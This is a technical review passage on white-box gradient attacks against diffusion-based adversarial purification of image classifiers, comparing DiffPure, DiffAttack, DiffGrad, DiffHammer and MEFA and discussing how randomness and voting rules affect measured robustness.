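Adversarial training clearly transfers badly to other kinds of attack. The results in DiffPure's row are less certain because they rely on the same approximate gradients as the 70.64% figure. It is plausible that the type of attack makes little difference to the purifier, since it wasn't trained on any attack, but the comparison probably exaggerates its lead.

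### Random and deterministic denoising

The reverse process has a deterministic counterpart. Song and colleagues showed that the ordinary differential equation

$$dx = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x + \nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big]dt$$

produces the same distribution of images at every time as the random process does. It halves the weight of the score and drops the fresh noise. Nie and colleagues substituted it for DiffPure's random denoising on CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$, keeping the random noise of the forward step. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. A Langevin sampler that used only the score for clean images did about as badly, with 38.54%.

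Nie and colleagues suggested that the deterministic version is weaker because it is less random. Another possible reason, based on the earlier Gaussian example, is that it removes less of the perturbation. If a share $\kappa$ survives random denoising, a share $\sqrt\kappa$ survives the deterministic version, so the 8% in that example becomes 28%. The deterministic version also preserves more genuine detail, which fits its higher clean accuracy.

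The difference between random and deterministic denoising was much smaller under Lee and Kim's stronger attack. With five denoising steps and the same type of sampler in attack and defence, random denoising scored 44.8% and deterministic denoising 37.2% at 100 forward steps. At 200 forward steps, random denoising scored 50.4% and deterministic denoising 51.3%. Much of the 31-point gap of 2022 therefore probably came from how Nie and colleagues computed gradients.

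Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of randomness in the denoising process on MNIST. Robust accuracy was 90.5% with deterministic denoising, 93.0% with the full random process and 93.4% with three quarters of that process's noise. Their MNIST attacks targeted only the classifier, so these small differences are weak evidence about robustness to an adaptive attacker.

### Running time

Each denoising step evaluates a large network, so the running time grows in proportion to $t^*$. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, the CIFAR-10 classifier alone took 0.055 seconds for one image. With DiffPure it took 5.1 seconds at $t^*=0.05$, 10.6 seconds at 0.1 and 15.4 seconds at 0.15. At $t^*=0.1$, purifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one at a time would take more than a day. Nie and colleagues named two main limitations: DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks, and it cannot repair corrupted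 colours because the diffusion model is sensitive to colour.

Using fewer, larger denoising steps would save time. When Zhang and colleagues cut their schedule from 100 steps to 25 on CIFAR-10, accuracy against a PGD attack on the classifier alone fell only from 89.3% to 88.0%. The same cut made images generated from pure noise much worse, raising their FID, a standard measure of distance from real images, from 4.2 to 22.4. Zhang and colleagues think purification tolerates large steps because it starts from a slightly noised image, which leaves less room for numerical error. But Lee and Kim found that extra denoising steps could make the purifier more robust to an attack on the whole system, especially with random denoising.

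## Differentiating through the diffusion purifier

Every step of DiffPure is differentiable, so a white-box attacker could in principle compute the exact gradient of the classification loss with respect to the input. This seemed to need too much memory, so Nie and colleagues approximated the gradient when they measured 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later attackers found better approximations and then an exact method, and the measured accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

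### Memory, numerical error and randomness

Ordinary backpropagation stores the whole network's internal values for every denoising step, so memory use grows linearly with the number of steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, measured 14.5 GB for five steps and 38.8 GB for 20 steps, with 16 CIFAR-10 images at a time. Thirty steps did not fit on a 49 GB graphics processor. At about 1.6 GB per extra step, DiffPure's 100 steps would need almost 170 GB.

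Approximations that save memory introduce numerical errors, which build up over the steps as they did for the Langevin samplers. DiffPure's randomness adds to the computation, because EOT averages the gradient over several purifications and each requires its own pass through the whole chain.

### Solving a second equation backwards

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats the gradient as a quantity that changes over time. Write the reverse process as $dx = f(x,t)\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w$, and let $a(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time $t$. At $t=0$ this is the gradient with respect to the purified image, which the classifier supplies. From there it follows

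$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a$$

up to $t^*$, where multiplying by $\sqrt\alpha$ gives the gradient with respect to the attacker's input. The equation contains no noise term, because adding noise to an image doesn't change the derivative.

The solver must evaluate $\partial f/\partial x$ at each intermediate image $x(t)$. The adjoint method reconstructs these images instead of storing them, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. It does this by solving the purification equation in the opposite direction, starting from the purified image and reusing the same noise.

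This gives the exact gradient with infinitely small steps, but with finite steps the reconstruction drifts away from the images the purifier produced, so the solver computes derivatives at the wrong images. Suppose each denoising step shrinks the difference between two images by 20%. A simple solver running in reverse computes the change from the point it has reached, so it stretches the difference by 20%, from 0.8 to 0.96 of its original size instead of back to 1. After ten steps in each direction, a third of the difference has disappeared.

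Lee and Kim tested the adjoint method on SODEF, a defence small enough for exact backpropagation. SODEF adds a block governed by a differential equation to a classifier. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, its accuracy was 57.8% with adjoint gradients and 49.3% with exact gradients. The classifier without SODEF scored 53.7%, so SODEF reduced robustness even though the adjoint result suggested an improvement.

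### Attacking a shorter purifier

A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. In Lee and Kim's surrogate process, the attacker therefore replaces the defender's 100 denoising steps with few enough to fit in memory, such as five. The attacker updates the perturbation using ordinary backpropagation through this shorter purifier. The attack's success is measured only by running the final adversarial image through the defender's full purifier.

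The surrogate replaces the purifier in both the forward and backward passes, whereas the substitute in BPDA replaces it only in the backward pass. This works because the surrogate is also a diffusion purifier, with outputs and derivatives similar to those of the original.

Two experiments suggest that the similarity is close enough on CIFAR-10. In the first, Lee and Kim raised the number of denoising steps in the attack from one to 20, while the defender used the full number, and the attack became only slightly stronger. With 200 forward steps of noise, extra denoising steps sometimes weakened it. In the second, they used gradients from random denoising to attack deterministic denoising, and vice versa. The mismatch never weakened the attack by more than 3.4 percentage points.

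### How much each approximation hid

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 with several combinations of gradient and attack:

| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (BPDA) | BPDA with EOT | 81.5% |
| Adjoint | PGD with EOT | 74.4% |
| Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| Surrogate | PGD with EOT | 46.8% |

BPDA is the weakest method because it doesn't account for what the purifier removes. In the Gaussian example from the discussion of DiffPure, the true gradient would give about 11 times as much weight to a direction where clean images vary a lot as to one where they hardly vary, but BPDA weights the two equally.

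The adjoint and surrogate rows are for the same kind of attack, so the 27.5-point gap between them comes from the gradients. Lee and Kim attribute it to the adjoint method's dependence on its numerical solver, and the SODEF test supports their explanation.

AutoAttack and PGD both used surrogate gradients, so the 16.8-point gap between them has a different cause. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 the gap was only 2.3 points. AutoAttack sets its step size according to whether the loss rises, which is unreliable when the loss is random. It also stops optimising an image after one misclassification, even though a fresh purification of the same image, with different noise, may well lead to the right label. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by continuing to optimise images after they were misclassified.

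The stopping rule is probably more to blame than the step size. Du and colleagues later used AutoAttack's adaptive steps with exact gradients, kept the image with the highest loss and purified it afresh. Accuracy was within about two percentage points of that under PGD with fixed steps.

Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack, backpropagating directly through the whole purifier if memory allows and through the surrogate process otherwise.

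### Storing images and recomputing steps

Gradient checkpointing saves memory without making the gradient less accurate. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016) described it as a way to train large networks. Applied to a purifier, it stores the image at each step but discards the network's internal values, then recomputes them one step at a time.

Take a purifier with three denoising steps. It noises the attacked image $x'$ to get $x_3$, and then denoises it:

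$$x_3 = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,n,\qquad x_2 = F_3(x_3, z_3),\qquad x_1 = F_2(x_2, z_2),\qquad x_0 = F_1(x_1, z_1).$$

Here $F_k$ is one denoising step and $z_k$ its noise. During the forward pass the attacker stores $x_3$, $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_0$, together with the noise or the random seed that generated it. The backward pass starts at the classifier and applies the chain rule:

$$\begin{aligned}
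a_0 &= \nabla_{x_0} L(g(x_0), y),\\
a_1 &= J_1(x_1)^{\top} a_0,\\
a_2 &= J_2(x_2)^{\top} a_1,\\
a_3 &= J_3(x_3)^{\top} a_2,\\
\nabla_{x'} L &= \sqrt{\alpha}\, a_3,
\end{aligned}$$

where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F_k$ with respect to its input image. To get $a_2$, for example, the attacker does the following.

1. Load $x_2$ and $z_2$, and recompute $F_2(x_2, z_2)$ while recording the network's internal values.
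2. Multiply the result by $a_1$, entry by entry, and add up the products, treating $a_1$ as a constant.
3. Differentiate this single number with respect to $x_2$, which gives $J_2(x_2)^{\top} a_1$.
4. Discard the internal values and move on to the next step.

The attacker never has to write out $J_2$, which has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. The same procedure works for any number of steps and gives the exact gradient for that draw of noise, apart from rounding. PGD with EOT then averages the gradients from several draws.

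Memory now has to hold one step's internal values plus the stored images, and a CIFAR-10 image takes up only 12 kilobytes. Kang and colleagues measured memory use of 2.8 GB for 20 steps and 3.9 GB for 1,000. Recomputing the steps requires an extra forward pass. Kang and colleagues found that this barely changed the running time, while Du and colleagues found that it doubled the time for their energy-based purifier.

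### Adding losses at intermediate steps

Kang and colleagues doubted that a gradient could survive the trip through DiffPure even with enough memory. A hundred denoising steps, each with a network of tens of layers, make a chain thousands of layers long, in which gradients may vanish or explode. DiffAttack therefore adds a second term to the classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\,\mathbb{E}\,d(x_t, x'_t)\big].$$

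In this formula, $x_t$ is the image at time $t$ as noise is added, $x'_t$ is the image at the same time as noise is removed, $d$ is a distance, and $w(t)$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The new term, the deviated-reconstruction loss, favours perturbations that make $x'_t$ deviate from $x_t$. It applies at intermediate steps, some of which are close to the attacker's input, so its gradient passes through fewer steps. Applying the term throughout the process worked better than applying it only near the beginning or the end.

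Disrupting the purifier doesn't necessarily change the predicted label. Nie and colleagues had found that attacking the diffusion model alone was much less effective than attacking the purifier and classifier together, which is a reason to doubt that the added loss helps.

A theorem is meant to justify it. The theorem bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. According to Kang and colleagues, pushing these distributions apart forces the diffusion model into inaccurate score estimates. One term of the bound is

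$$\sqrt{2 - 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{8(1-\alpha_t)}\Big)},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the value of $\alpha$ at time $t$. For a CIFAR-10 perturbation that uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, this term alone is about 1.41 at $t=0.1$. The bound therefore holds automatically, however accurate the score is, and says nothing about the link between the loss and score errors at this budget.

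Even so, Kang and colleagues reported much lower accuracy under DiffAttack than under earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.64% under the adjoint attack to 46.88% under DiffAttack at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, and from 78.58% to 64.06% at $\ell_2$ 0.5. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13% at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255. The adjoint method does not apply to purifiers based on a DDPM, a diffusion model that works in discrete steps. For one such purifier, accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 fell from 75.00% under BPDA to 54.69% under DiffAttack.

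These figures may be less precise than they look. Kang and colleagues report testing 512 images, but all 15 robust accuracies in their main tables for DiffAttack are multiples of 1/128, which would be extremely unlikely if they had tested more than 128. With 128 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points.

Accounts also differ on which gradients DiffAttack used. Kang and colleagues describe a "segment-wise forwarding-backwarding algorithm", which is gradient checkpointing with one step per segment. However, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, and Du and colleagues both report that DiffAttack kept the adjoint method for DiffPure. Du and colleagues also say that it doesn't compute true gradients for the DDPM purifier, because of the added loss. This criticism is weak, because a different loss changes what the attacker maximises, but the gradient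 of that loss can still be exact. The DiffAttack code that they print as evidence multiplies the output by the incoming gradient and differentiates the sum, which is the usual way to apply the chain rule.

### Faults in checkpointing code

A mistake in checkpointing code can go unnoticed because the program still returns a gradient and the attack still runs, but the defence looks more robust than it is. Kassis and colleagues identified five weaknesses in earlier gradient attacks and wrote DiffGrad, the gradient module of their DiffBreak toolkit, to fix them.

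Earlier attacks typically averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 purifications per step. For one CIFAR-10 image, Kassis and colleagues estimated the gradient 20 times at each of several numbers of purifications and measured how much the estimates differed. The differences shrank up to about 64 purifications and changed little after that. If the random error falls with the square root of the number of purifications, going from 10 to 128 cuts it by a factor of 3.6. DiffGrad runs the purifications in parallel, so a gradient averaged over 128 of them takes 53 seconds instead of the 36 minutes it would take to run them one by one.

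Torchsde, a popular library for solving stochastic differential equations, can cause mismatched time steps. It converts the starting time to another number format, and if the recomputation keeps the original format, rounding makes the two sets of time steps drift apart. On one CIFAR-10 image at $t^*=0.1$, the difference between the faulty gradient and the correct one was 100% of the correct gradient's length. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the two gradients were nearly perpendicular, but perpendicular vectors of equal length would differ by 141%. A faulty gradient that kept the correct direction but shrank almost to zero would also differ by about 100%, and it would do no harm to an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which uses only the signs. The measurement therefore shows that the gradient was wrong, but not how much this weakened the attack. Kassis and colleagues say only that several earlier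 attacks "likely" relied on torchsde.

Code that doesn't reproduce the noise recomputes a slightly different purification from the one it stored. For DiffPure this matters little. The derivative of one of its steps is

$$J = \Big(1+\tfrac{h}{2}\beta(t)\Big) I + h\,\beta(t)\,\frac{\partial s_\theta}{\partial x},$$

which depends on the stored image but not on the noise added afterwards. It can matter for purifiers that also compare the image with the input at each step, known as guided purifiers, and for these the earlier code also left out the gradients through the guidance. Even with the noise fixed, the graphics library may choose a different algorithm for the same calculation during recomputation. That changed the gradient by only 0.007%.

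The last fault concerns the surrogate process. DiffHammer, an attack that Wang, Fu and colleagues published in 2024, ran the purifier with time steps of 0.01 and stored the images. Its backward pass used those images with time steps of 0.02, so it differentiated steps that the purifier had never taken. A correct surrogate uses the larger time steps in both passes. In tests on one CIFAR-10 image, the error was again about as large as the correct gradient.

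### What corrected gradients changed

With DiffGrad, Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 48.05% at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and each final image purified once. They ran AutoAttack for only 10 steps, averaging over 128 purifications at each step. Yiming Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, had reported 62.11% with checkpointed gradients. Kassis and colleagues attribute the 14-point gap to errors in the earlier gradients, but their attack also used many more purifications per step, which may explain part of the gap.

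In a second, closer comparison, Kassis and colleagues repeated a test in which the attack succeeds if any of 20 purifications of the final image is misclassified. This time they averaged only 10 purifications per step. Accuracy was 30.86%, compared with 56.25% in the earlier work. The 25-point gap is hard to explain unless the earlier gradients were faulty.

Yet 48.05% is no lower than the 46.84% Lee and Kim measured with surrogate gradients in 2023. The corrected code brought checkpointing level with an approximation that takes less compute, at least when a single purification decides the label. When the label was decided by a majority of ten purifications, exact gradients made the attack stronger, lowering accuracy to 39.45%, compared with 43.75% for the surrogate. Kassis and colleagues call this unequivocal proof, though the difference is 11 images out of 256.

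DiffGrad also allowed a separate test of DiffAttack's added losses. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16, majority-vote accuracy was 39.45% both with and without them. On ImageNet with the vision transformer DeiT-S, they weakened the attack: accuracy was 42.21% with them and 32.81% without. Against a guided purifier on CIFAR-10, they gave the attack an advantage of only six images out of 256. The plain classification loss acts only at the end of the chain, so its success suggests that vanishing gradients were not the main obstacle.

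Kassis and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. They say an attack with accurate gradients implicitly optimises the score network's weights and turns the purifier into a generator of adversarial images. This is misleading because the weights never change and the attacker only chooses the input image. The theorem's proof establishes only that the average of the gradients over many purifications converges to the gradient of the expected probability of misclassification. This is a good reason to use the plain loss, but it doesn't show that a successful perturbation exists within the budget.

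### A second exact-gradient attack

Du and colleagues applied MEFA, the attack they had used on the energy-based purifier, to the diffusion purifiers as well. It combines checkpointing with a separate evaluation. The attack saves its final images, and the evaluation purifies them again with fresh noise, so an attack gets no credit for one lucky draw during the optimisation. Du and colleagues also reran DiffAttack from its own code and put its images through the same evaluation. All attacks used 510 CIFAR-10 images, WideResNet-28-10 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, with AutoAttack's adaptive step size:

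| Purifier | Attack | Accuracy, one purification | Accuracy, average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | MEFA | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack, rerun | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| DDPM | MEFA | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| DDPM | DiffAttack, rerun | 64.70% | 67.65% |

Averaging over 50 purifications lowered accuracy under MEFA but raised it under DiffAttack. Averaging makes an error nearly certain if the perturbation fools the system on most draws, but restores the correct label if it does so on only a minority. DiffAttack's images evidently depended more on chance to fool the system. Accuracies under DiffAttack after one fresh purification were also 9 to 10 points higher than Kang and colleagues had reported.

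DiffAttack's weakness against DiffPure probably lay in its gradients. It did worse than a plain exact-gradient attack when Du and colleagues ran it with its original gradients, but about equally well on CIFAR-10 when Kassis and colleagues corrected them. The larger gap for the DDPM purifier is harder to explain, because DiffAttack's published algorithm applies the chain rule there. The cause could be the added loss or a fault in the code, and neither team ran the experiment that would distinguish between these.

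With PGD and fixed steps, MEFA left DiffPure with 43.53% accuracy after one purification at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 and 70.00% at $\ell_2$ 0.5. The three strongest attacks on DiffPure at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 therefore give similar results despite very different settings:

| Attack by | Gradient | Images | Attack steps | Purifications per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 512 | 200 | 20 | 46.84% |
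| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 256 | 10 | 128 | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 510 | 100 | 20 | 43.53% |

The standard errors are about three percentage points for 256 images and just over two for the larger samples, so the differences could be due to chance. Kassis and colleagues report much lower figures, such as 17.19%, when they count an image as broken if any of ten purifications fails.

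Du and colleagues also retested the approximate methods. The surrogate attack left 50.39% accuracy after one purification, which suggests that exact gradients make the attack several points stronger, but the runs aren't directly comparable because clean accuracy was only 80% in the surrogate run, compared with 89% for MEFA. The adjoint attack left 88.33%, only 5 points below the clean accuracy of 93.33%. (Du and colleagues report using 100 images for that test, but the percentages fit a sample of 60.) The adjoint method was also the slowest, at 23 minutes per image, compared with 18 for MEFA and 4 for the surrogate.

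The surrogate may be less reliable on larger images. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, Lee and Kim's attack left DiffPure with 38.7% accuracy, close to the 40.9% that Nie and colleagues had reported. Du and colleagues' attack, MEFA, left it with 24% after one purification, on a sample of only 100 images. MEFA ran for 50 steps and Lee and Kim's attack for 20, so the gap may come from the number of steps, the gradients or both.

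### Judging a reported gradient attack

The following checks help to decide whether a gradient attack on a diffusion purifier was strong enough for its result to mean much.

1. The attack should use exact gradients through the purifier that the defender runs. BPDA or the adjoint method alone is not enough, since they left DiffPure about 35 and 28 points above the surrogate attack.
2. The evaluators should compare the checkpointed gradient with ordinary backpropagation on a run short enough to fit in memory, using the same noise. Du and colleagues report agreement to within about one part in a million.
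3. Every image that the code recomputes should match the one it stored. Kassis and colleagues checked this at every time step.
4. A surrogate attack should use the same short run forwards and backwards, and test the final image on the full purifier. Its designers should also vary the number of surrogate steps.
5. Increasing the number of purifications per attack step, for instance from 20 to 64, should hardly change the accuracy. The same goes for doubling the number of attack steps.
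6. The results should include PGD with EOT as well as AutoAttack. The attack should keep improving an image after the first misclassification, and the final test should use fresh noise.
7. Any special loss should beat the plain classification loss when both use the same correct gradients.
8. The report should give the number of test images and the rule for counting a success. With 256 images per attack, two accuracies near 50% need to differ by about nine points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, unless both attacks used the same images.

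## Random purification, repeated attempts and majority votes

Even exact gradients don't settle how robust a random purifier is, because the measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a failure. The same image can get the right label on one attempt and the wrong label on the next, so every attacked image $x'$ has a failure probability

$$p(x') = \Pr_r\big[g(f_r(x')) \ne y\big],$$

where $r$ is the purifier's random draw.

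### Four ways to count a failure

Single-purification accuracy is the chance that one purification leads to the right label, $1-p$, averaged over the test images. Worst-of-N accuracy is the chance that $N$ purifications all do so, $(1-p)^N$, averaged in the same way. Majority-vote accuracy describes a system that purifies each image several times and returns the most common label. Expected-prediction accuracy describes a system that averages the class scores $Z$ instead of counting labels:

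$$F(x') = \mathbb{E}_r\big[Z(f_r(x'))\big].$$

If an attacked image has $p = 0.2$, the four rules give very different failure rates:

| Rule | Deployment it describes | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Single purification | A login system that allows one attempt | 20% |
| Worst-of-10 | A system to which the attacker can submit the image ten times | 89% |
| Majority of ten | A service that purifies each image ten times and takes a vote | 0.6% |
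| Expected prediction | A service that averages the scores of very many purifications | 0% or 100% |

The 89% is $1-0.8^{10}$, the chance of at least one failure in ten purifications, and the 0.6% is the chance of six or more. A five-all tie has a further 2.6% chance, so the vote's failure rate also depends on how ties are broken. The expected prediction is deterministic, so a given attack either always works or never does. The expected prediction can also differ from the majority vote. If the true class scores one point higher than a wrong class after each of two purifications, but five points lower after a third, the vote picks the true class and the average picks the wrong one.

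An attacker who can resubmit without limit is almost certain to succeed eventually, even if $p$ is small. At $p=0.01$, the attacker succeeds within 100 attempts 63% of the time and within 500 attempts 99% of the time. The defender could derive the noise from the image itself, so that the same file always gets the same noise, but the attacker could then change one pixel slightly to get a new draw.

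Voting helps the defender only if the right label is the most common one. If each purification run leads to a misclassification with probability $p=0.6$, and all the errors fall on the same wrong label, a majority vote over ten runs fails 63% of the time and a vote over 128 runs fails about 99% of the time.

Average accuracy over images also doesn't determine accuracy under repeated attempts. Suppose one defence has $p=0.5$ on every image, while another has $p=0$ on half of them and $p=1$ on the rest. Both have a single-purification accuracy of 50%, but their worst-of-10 accuracies are 0.1% and 50%.

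Hill and colleagues argued in 2020 that a fair evaluation must judge an attack by the defence's expected prediction, averaging over enough purifications to approximate it well. Earlier evaluations had typically used one purification, or the 10 to 30 that the attack itself used. This standard suits a service that averages predictions over many purifications, but DiffPure purifies each image only once. Kassis and colleagues argue that a single trial overstates robustness, that the worst of several understates it, and that a majority vote reconciles the two. These are better understood as measurements of different deployments, because a majority vote doesn't protect a system that purifies only once.

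Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, recommend avoiding randomness wherever possible and, where a defence does include it, also evaluating a deterministic counterpart. They found that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and that a defence often doesn't need it to stay robust. For a deterministic system, $p$ is always 0 or 1, so submitting the same image again gains nothing.

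On clean CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier had 91.0% accuracy per purification, but when each image was purified ten times, only 76.6% were classified correctly all ten times. Worst-of-10 results under attack should therefore be compared with 76.6%. By contrast, Du and colleagues found that averaging 50 purifications raised clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3% for DiffPure, and from 72.2% to 85.7% for their energy-based purifier.

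### Measuring the risk of repeated attempts

The figures of 91.0% and 76.6% come from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which made repeated attempts central to its evaluation. It gives the example of laboratories that use face recognition to admit staff and allow five attempts. An evaluator who purifies each image once cannot measure the risk from repeated attempts. At $p=0.2$, one purification succeeds 80% of the time, but ten in a row all succeed only 11% of the time. Under the paper's attack on DiffPure, 46% of CIFAR-10 images failed on some of ten purifications and not on others.

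Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving $M$ attempts exists only if the evaluator runs at least $M$ purifications. If $n$ out of $N$ purifications fail, the estimate is

$$\binom{N-M}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n},$$

which is the chance that $M$ purifications picked at random from the $N$ include no failure. Four failures in 20 purifications give an estimate of 4.3% for ten attempts. The simpler estimate $(1-n/N)^M$ gives 10.7% and is too high on average.

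Wang and colleagues and Kassis and colleagues both count failures while the attack is still running, so their "worst-of-10" is harsher than testing ten purifications of one image. Wang and colleagues test ten purifications at every attack step and keep the lowest accuracy over all the steps. Kassis and colleagues stop at the first failure. With 100 steps, an image can have up to 1,000 chances to fail. If each purification had a 0.5% chance of failing, 99% of images would fail at some point during the attack, but only 5% would fail in a single set of ten fresh purifications.

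Under this procedure, the attacker can submit every intermediate image to the real system, which is much closer to unlimited resubmission than to ten login attempts. Du and colleagues instead test only finished images.

The difference can be large. With the same WideResNet-70-16 classifier on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, DiffPure scored 17.2% when Kassis and colleagues tested ten purifications at every attack step. It scored 35.2% when they purified the final image 20 times, again counting any failure as a success for the attacker. The second attack had only 20 steps instead of up to 100, which may explain part of the gap, although 20 purifications of the final image should have been a harder test than ten.

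### DiffHammer: attacking the vulnerable runs

EOT averages gradients over the purifier's random draws, and these gradients can cancel when different draws require different perturbations. Wang and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma. They divide the possible draws into $S_1$, the largest set that a single perturbation can fool, and $S_0$, the rest. Their attack, DiffHammer, tries to identify the draws in $S_1$ and target only those.

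A theorem supports this choice. It gives conditions under which averaging over two sets of draws does worse than attacking one set alone, when the best perturbations for the two sets lie far apart. The theorem holds because its loss has no lower limit. If attacks are judged instead by how often they fool the system on average, the best perturbation cannot do worse than one aimed at a single set.

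Suppose that 60% of draws belong to one set and 40% to the other, and that a loss $L$ corresponds to a failure probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$. A perturbation with loss 4 on the first set and $-20$ on the second has an average loss of $-5.6$ but fools the system on 59% of draws. A compromise with loss $-1$ on both sets has a higher average loss but fools the system on only 27%. The gradient dilemma is therefore partly due to the choice of loss, since averaging failure probabilities instead would rank these two perturbations correctly.

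DiffHammer uses expectation maximisation, a method that alternates between estimating hidden group membership and improving a solution. Each attack step works as follows.

1. Purify the current image ten times. Record the loss $L_i$ of each result and its gradient $v_i$ with respect to the purified image, which is cheap because it involves only the classifier.
2. Find one change $\Delta$ to the purified images that would fool as many runs as possible, by maximising $\sum_i \sigma(L_i + \Delta^{\top} v_i)$. The function $\sigma$ turns a loss into a probability.
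3. Give each run the weight $q_i = \sigma(L_i + \Delta^{\top} v_i)$, so that runs the shared change would fool count for more.
4. Compute the weighted average of the cheap gradients, $\frac{1}{10}\sum_i q_i v_i$.
5. Choose the run whose own best change would also do most damage to the others, and backpropagate the average through that run's purification only.
6. Blend the result with the gradient from the previous step, and pass it to an ordinary attack such as AutoAttack.

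Step 5, which Wang and colleagues call gradient grafting, replaces ten backward passes through the purifier with one. When they backpropagated through all ten purifications instead, DiffPure's average accuracy fell by only another 3.5 points, and the attack took about ten times as much computation. Leaving out the purifier's derivative altogether raised average accuracy by 27 points.

They tested 512 CIFAR-10 images at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, with three restarts of 50 steps each. DiffPure's accuracies with a WideResNet-70-16 were:

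| Attack | Average of ten purifications | Worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 70.7% | 36.7% |
| DiffAttack | 57.6% | 33.8% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.7% | 31.1% |
| DMI | 45.6% | 25.2% |
| DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% |

DiffHammer came within 10% of the best result in about 20 steps. Its advantage was larger on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, where it reduced DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy to 31.3% at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, compared with 46.9% for PGD. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, it did little better than PGD, at 41.4% compared with 44.5%.

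DMI was designed to make adversarial examples transfer between models, by varying the input at random and adding momentum. It achieved most of DiffHammer's improvement over PGD without selecting any runs, which complicates the explanation. Much of the problem with plain PGD may therefore have been unstable gradients, which several methods can stabilise.

### Do accurate gradients make selection unnecessary?

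Kassis and colleagues think they do. They repeated the attacks with DiffGrad, which corrects the fault in DiffHammer's gradient code, on 256 CIFAR-10 images with the same classifier and budget. Both teams also tested GDMP, a guided purifier:

| Purifier | Attack | Worst-of-10, Wang and colleagues | Worst-of-10, DiffGrad | Majority of ten, DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard | 31.1% | 17.2% | 39.5% |
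| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.8% | 15.6% | 39.5% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.7% | 10.2% | 38.3% |
| GDMP | Standard | 36.9% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.7% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.5% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

The standard attack is PGD in Wang and colleagues' column and AutoAttack with DiffGrad. (Kassis and colleagues' own table swaps the two PGD results.)

The majority-vote results support Kassis and colleagues. DiffHammer succeeded on only three more images than the standard attack against DiffPure, and on 22 fewer against GDMP. This makes sense, because concentrating on a vulnerable minority of runs doesn't help an attacker who needs most runs to fail.

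The worst-of-10 results are less clear. On DiffPure, DiffHammer broke 18 more of the 256 images than the standard attack did with equally accurate gradients. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but chance would usually produce a smaller gap. Selection may still be useful when one failure of the defence is enough for the attack to succeed.

Kassis and colleagues also argue from their theorem that there is no fixed division between vulnerable and invulnerable runs. But if two random draws need opposite perturbations, computing both gradients exactly doesn't remove the conflict.

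On ImageNet at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, Kassis and colleagues used eight purifications per image:

| Classifier | Purifier | Clean accuracy by vote | Worst-of-8 | Majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 77.0% | 12.1% | 29.7% |
| DeiT-S | DiffPure | 77.3% | 21.1% | 32.8% |
| DeiT-S | GDMP | 75.0% | 20.7% | 32.8% |

### How many votes?

More votes made the purifiers more robust. When Kassis and colleagues raised the number of votes from 10 to 128 on CIFAR-10, majority-vote accuracy rose from 39.5% to 47.7% for DiffPure and from 16.8% to 32.8% for GDMP. Accuracy rose even though the attacker also averaged gradients over 128 purifications instead of 10.

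The attack's stopping rule probably explains part of the rise. The attack ends as soon as a majority of purifications fails, so it can succeed by luck. With $p=0.4$, most purifications in a large vote should succeed, but at least six of ten fail 17% of the time. Over 20 steps, this would almost certainly happen at least once. A majority of 128 purifications would fail less than 1% of the time. The 39.5% may therefore understate how well a vote of ten would hold up against a finished adversarial image.

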